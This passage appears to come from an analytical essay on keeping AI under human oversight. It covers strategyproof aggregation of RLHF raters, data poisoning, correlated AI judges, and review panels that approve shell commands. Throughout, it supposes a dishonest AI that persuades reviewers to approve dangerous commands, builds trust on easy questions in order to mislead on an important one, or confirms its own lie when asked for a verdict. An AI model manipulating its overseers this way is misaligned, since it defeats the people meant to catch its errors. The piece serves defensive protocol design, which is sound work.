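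When a program can check the answer, the designer can train the model on the results of those checks instead of on preference labels. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that this leaves an attacker no preference labels to corrupt. The method works for arithmetic or for code that must pass a test, but not for deciding whether a contract clause is fair.

### Raters who want to steer the AI

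Some raters misreport their preferences because they want the AI to share their views. A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a result she likes better by misreporting. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that existing methods are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad.

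Exaggeration is the simplest example. Suppose five raters want an AI's level of caution to be 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and the organiser takes the average, which is 5. If the rater who wants 8 reports 23 instead, the average becomes 8, as she wanted. If the organiser takes the median, it is 5 whether she reports 8 or 23. She can change it only by reporting less than 5, which moves it further from 8.

Real preferences have many dimensions, and strategyproofness can then reduce the benefit an AI provides. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, the worst-case benefit of any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of what the best possible AI would provide. The proof relies on the classical theorem that a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or always choose between the same two options. Their method estimates each rater's preferences, takes medians and allows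 for uncertainty in the estimates. It is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and labels grow, but only if the designer can adjust the relevant features of the AI's behaviour independently.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines another strategyproof rule, random dictatorship, where the organiser picks one rater at random and follows her preferences. Nobody gains by lying, because a rater's report matters only if she is picked, and then she gets what she asked for. The same is true of a saboteur. Strategyproof methods give raters a reason to report their preferences truthfully, but they don't protect against a rater who wants to do harm.

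### Good intentions and control

Since the malicious class covers careless people too, a protocol that withstands malice also withstands carelessness. A designer who can rule out bad intentions has a milder problem if the careless person's errors have nothing to do with the AI. But if those errors depend on what the AI tells her, a dishonest AI can choose them, and the problem may be no milder.

If three of the five reviewers always accept the AI's suggestion, the AI can get three votes for a dangerous command by recommending approval, just as it could if they were saboteurs. The reviewers may sincerely want to protect the shared branches, but in Lindell and Pinkas's terms they are still corrupted, because they follow the attacker's instructions. Basin and colleagues' untrained human behaves the same way, doing whatever an attacker tells her.

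Few people follow an AI every time, but many follow one often. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five difficult questions on science, logic and probability with an AI. When nobody told them the right answers, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that had always been right.

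As a rough illustration, suppose each of the five reviewers adopts a wrong suggestion 48% of the time and otherwise errs 10% of the time. Even if they decide independently, the majority is wrong in 56% of the cases where the AI misleads them. That is twice the error rate of a panel with two saboteurs.

People also become less willing to admit that they don't know something when they can consult an AI. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, choosing details that the AI usually got wrong. In one of the five experiments, participants declined to answer 44% of the time without the AI and 3% of the time when they could consult it. In another, access to the AI reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Answering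 questions about films is very different from reviewing shell commands, but a reviewer who never feels unsure won't pass difficult cases to a colleague.

Developers can also take the AI's word without asking for advice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Such developers would approve the actions of an agent that misdescribed its plan.

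The UN handbook mentions an especially strong attacker who moves from one participant to another during the computation, and says a real example is hard to imagine. An AI that persuades whichever reviewer is on duty comes close to being one.

### Asking the AI for the verdict

An overseer can give up her vote more directly by pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting its answer. If the chatbot is the AI under review, it judges its own work. Running Li and colleagues' debate protocol 200 times catches a lie about 96% of the time if the overseer answers the last question correctly. If she instead asks Alice, the lying debater, Alice can confirm her own claim every time, and the protocol never catches the lie.

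*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33–46% of crowdworkers used a language model for a summarisation task. If raters on five-person panels independently used the same model at those rates, it would control a majority of the votes on 20–43% of panels. Raters may use language models less often for simple choices.

A copy in a separate conversation is somewhat less dangerous. It may not know which answer the first copy is defending, and if it answers honestly, it may contradict the first copy's lie. Debate with cross-examination uses separate copies for a similar reason. But a copy is likely to repeat an honest mistake, and a model that consistently favours a false claim will favour it in both conversations.

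Using a different model helps only partly. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.53 between AI judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Kohli's nine AI judges were all wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

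AI judges may also be too lenient towards models that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model grade free-text answers. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Those models are now old, but if the trend has continued, choosing a different chatbot protects less than it used to.

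### What careless people don't do

Careless people have no plan, so a protocol needs fewer reviewers to guard against them than against saboteurs. If everyone errs independently 10% of the time, five reviewers are enough to keep the panel's error rate below 1%. Tolerating one saboteur requires nine reviewers, and tolerating two requires eleven. An employer who can rule out saboteurs therefore needs only about half as many reviewers.

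The saving depends on errors being independent both of the AI and of each other. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that raters' inconsistencies leaned systematically in particular directions. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the prompts. These raters' errors should not be treated as random, even though nobody had coordinated them.

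Employers can also retrain careless people. When participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments learned the right answer after each conversation, an AI that had always been wrong persuaded them only 21% of the time. At that rate, the error rate for the panel of five would fall from 56% to 15%. But feedback also taught people to trust an AI with a good record, and that AI persuaded them 67% of the time. Even when it argued for a false claim in the last conversation, it persuaded people more often than chance would explain. A dishonest AI could therefore earn trust on easy questions and use it to mislead people on an important one.

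Paying people for accuracy helps less. Marcoccia and colleagues paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one. In the experiment where access to the AI had reduced the share of correct answers to 10%, payment raised it to 17%, about half of what paid participants achieved without the AI. It is simpler to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that this reduces over-reliance, but it doesn't help if people have already asked a chatbot.

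A careless person usually makes no effort to hide from an audit, while a saboteur can answer every test item correctly. But a careless person who copies the AI's answers may pass without trying to. Suppose the AI is right on 99% of the known-answer items, and the organiser flags anyone who misses two or more out of 20. This would flag a copier less than 2% of the time, compared with 12% for an honest person who gets 3% of items wrong. The copier looks like the better rater, and the audit can detect the copying only if it includes items that the AI gets wrong.

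### Choosing an assumption for a workplace

An employer can test whether overseers' errors depend on the AI by separating results according to whether the AI's suggestions were right. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison. On questions where the AI was unsure, showing people its two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the suggestions were correct, but brought no significant gain when the suggestions were wrong.

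For command reviews, the employer could plant dangerous commands, each with a recommendation to approve it, and hide the recommendation from a random half of the reviewers. If both groups miss about 10%, the careless assumption is plausible. With about 200 planted commands in each group, the test would detect a rise from 10% to 20% about four times out of five. The employer should also compare which commands different reviewers miss, and make sure that the reviewers aren't consulting a chatbot. The employer has to repeat the test whenever the AI changes, because a new model may be more persuasive or better at recognising planted commands.

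If the AI's recommendation increases the error rate, the designer can treat the reviewers who follow it as hostile and the others as careless. For example, if two in every five reviewers tend to follow the AI, a panel of five should be able to withstand two saboteurs when the AI is wrong. This approximation is cautious because people who only sometimes follow the AI do less damage than saboteurs.

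No such test can show that a workplace has no saboteurs, because a saboteur can behave well until the case that matters. The designer instead needs evidence about who would gain from a wrong verdict, how easily one person could obtain several accounts, and how many people an outsider would have to bribe. Assuming malice is also reasonable if a single wrong verdict could do irreversible damage.

Random assignment makes sabotage harder. If 5 of 100 reviewers are hostile and the employer draws five reviewers at random for each command, the hostile ones form a majority only about once in 1,700 draws. If reviewers can pick their own cases, three hostile reviewers can pick the same case. But random assignment doesn't help against an AI that can persuade most of the 100 reviewers.
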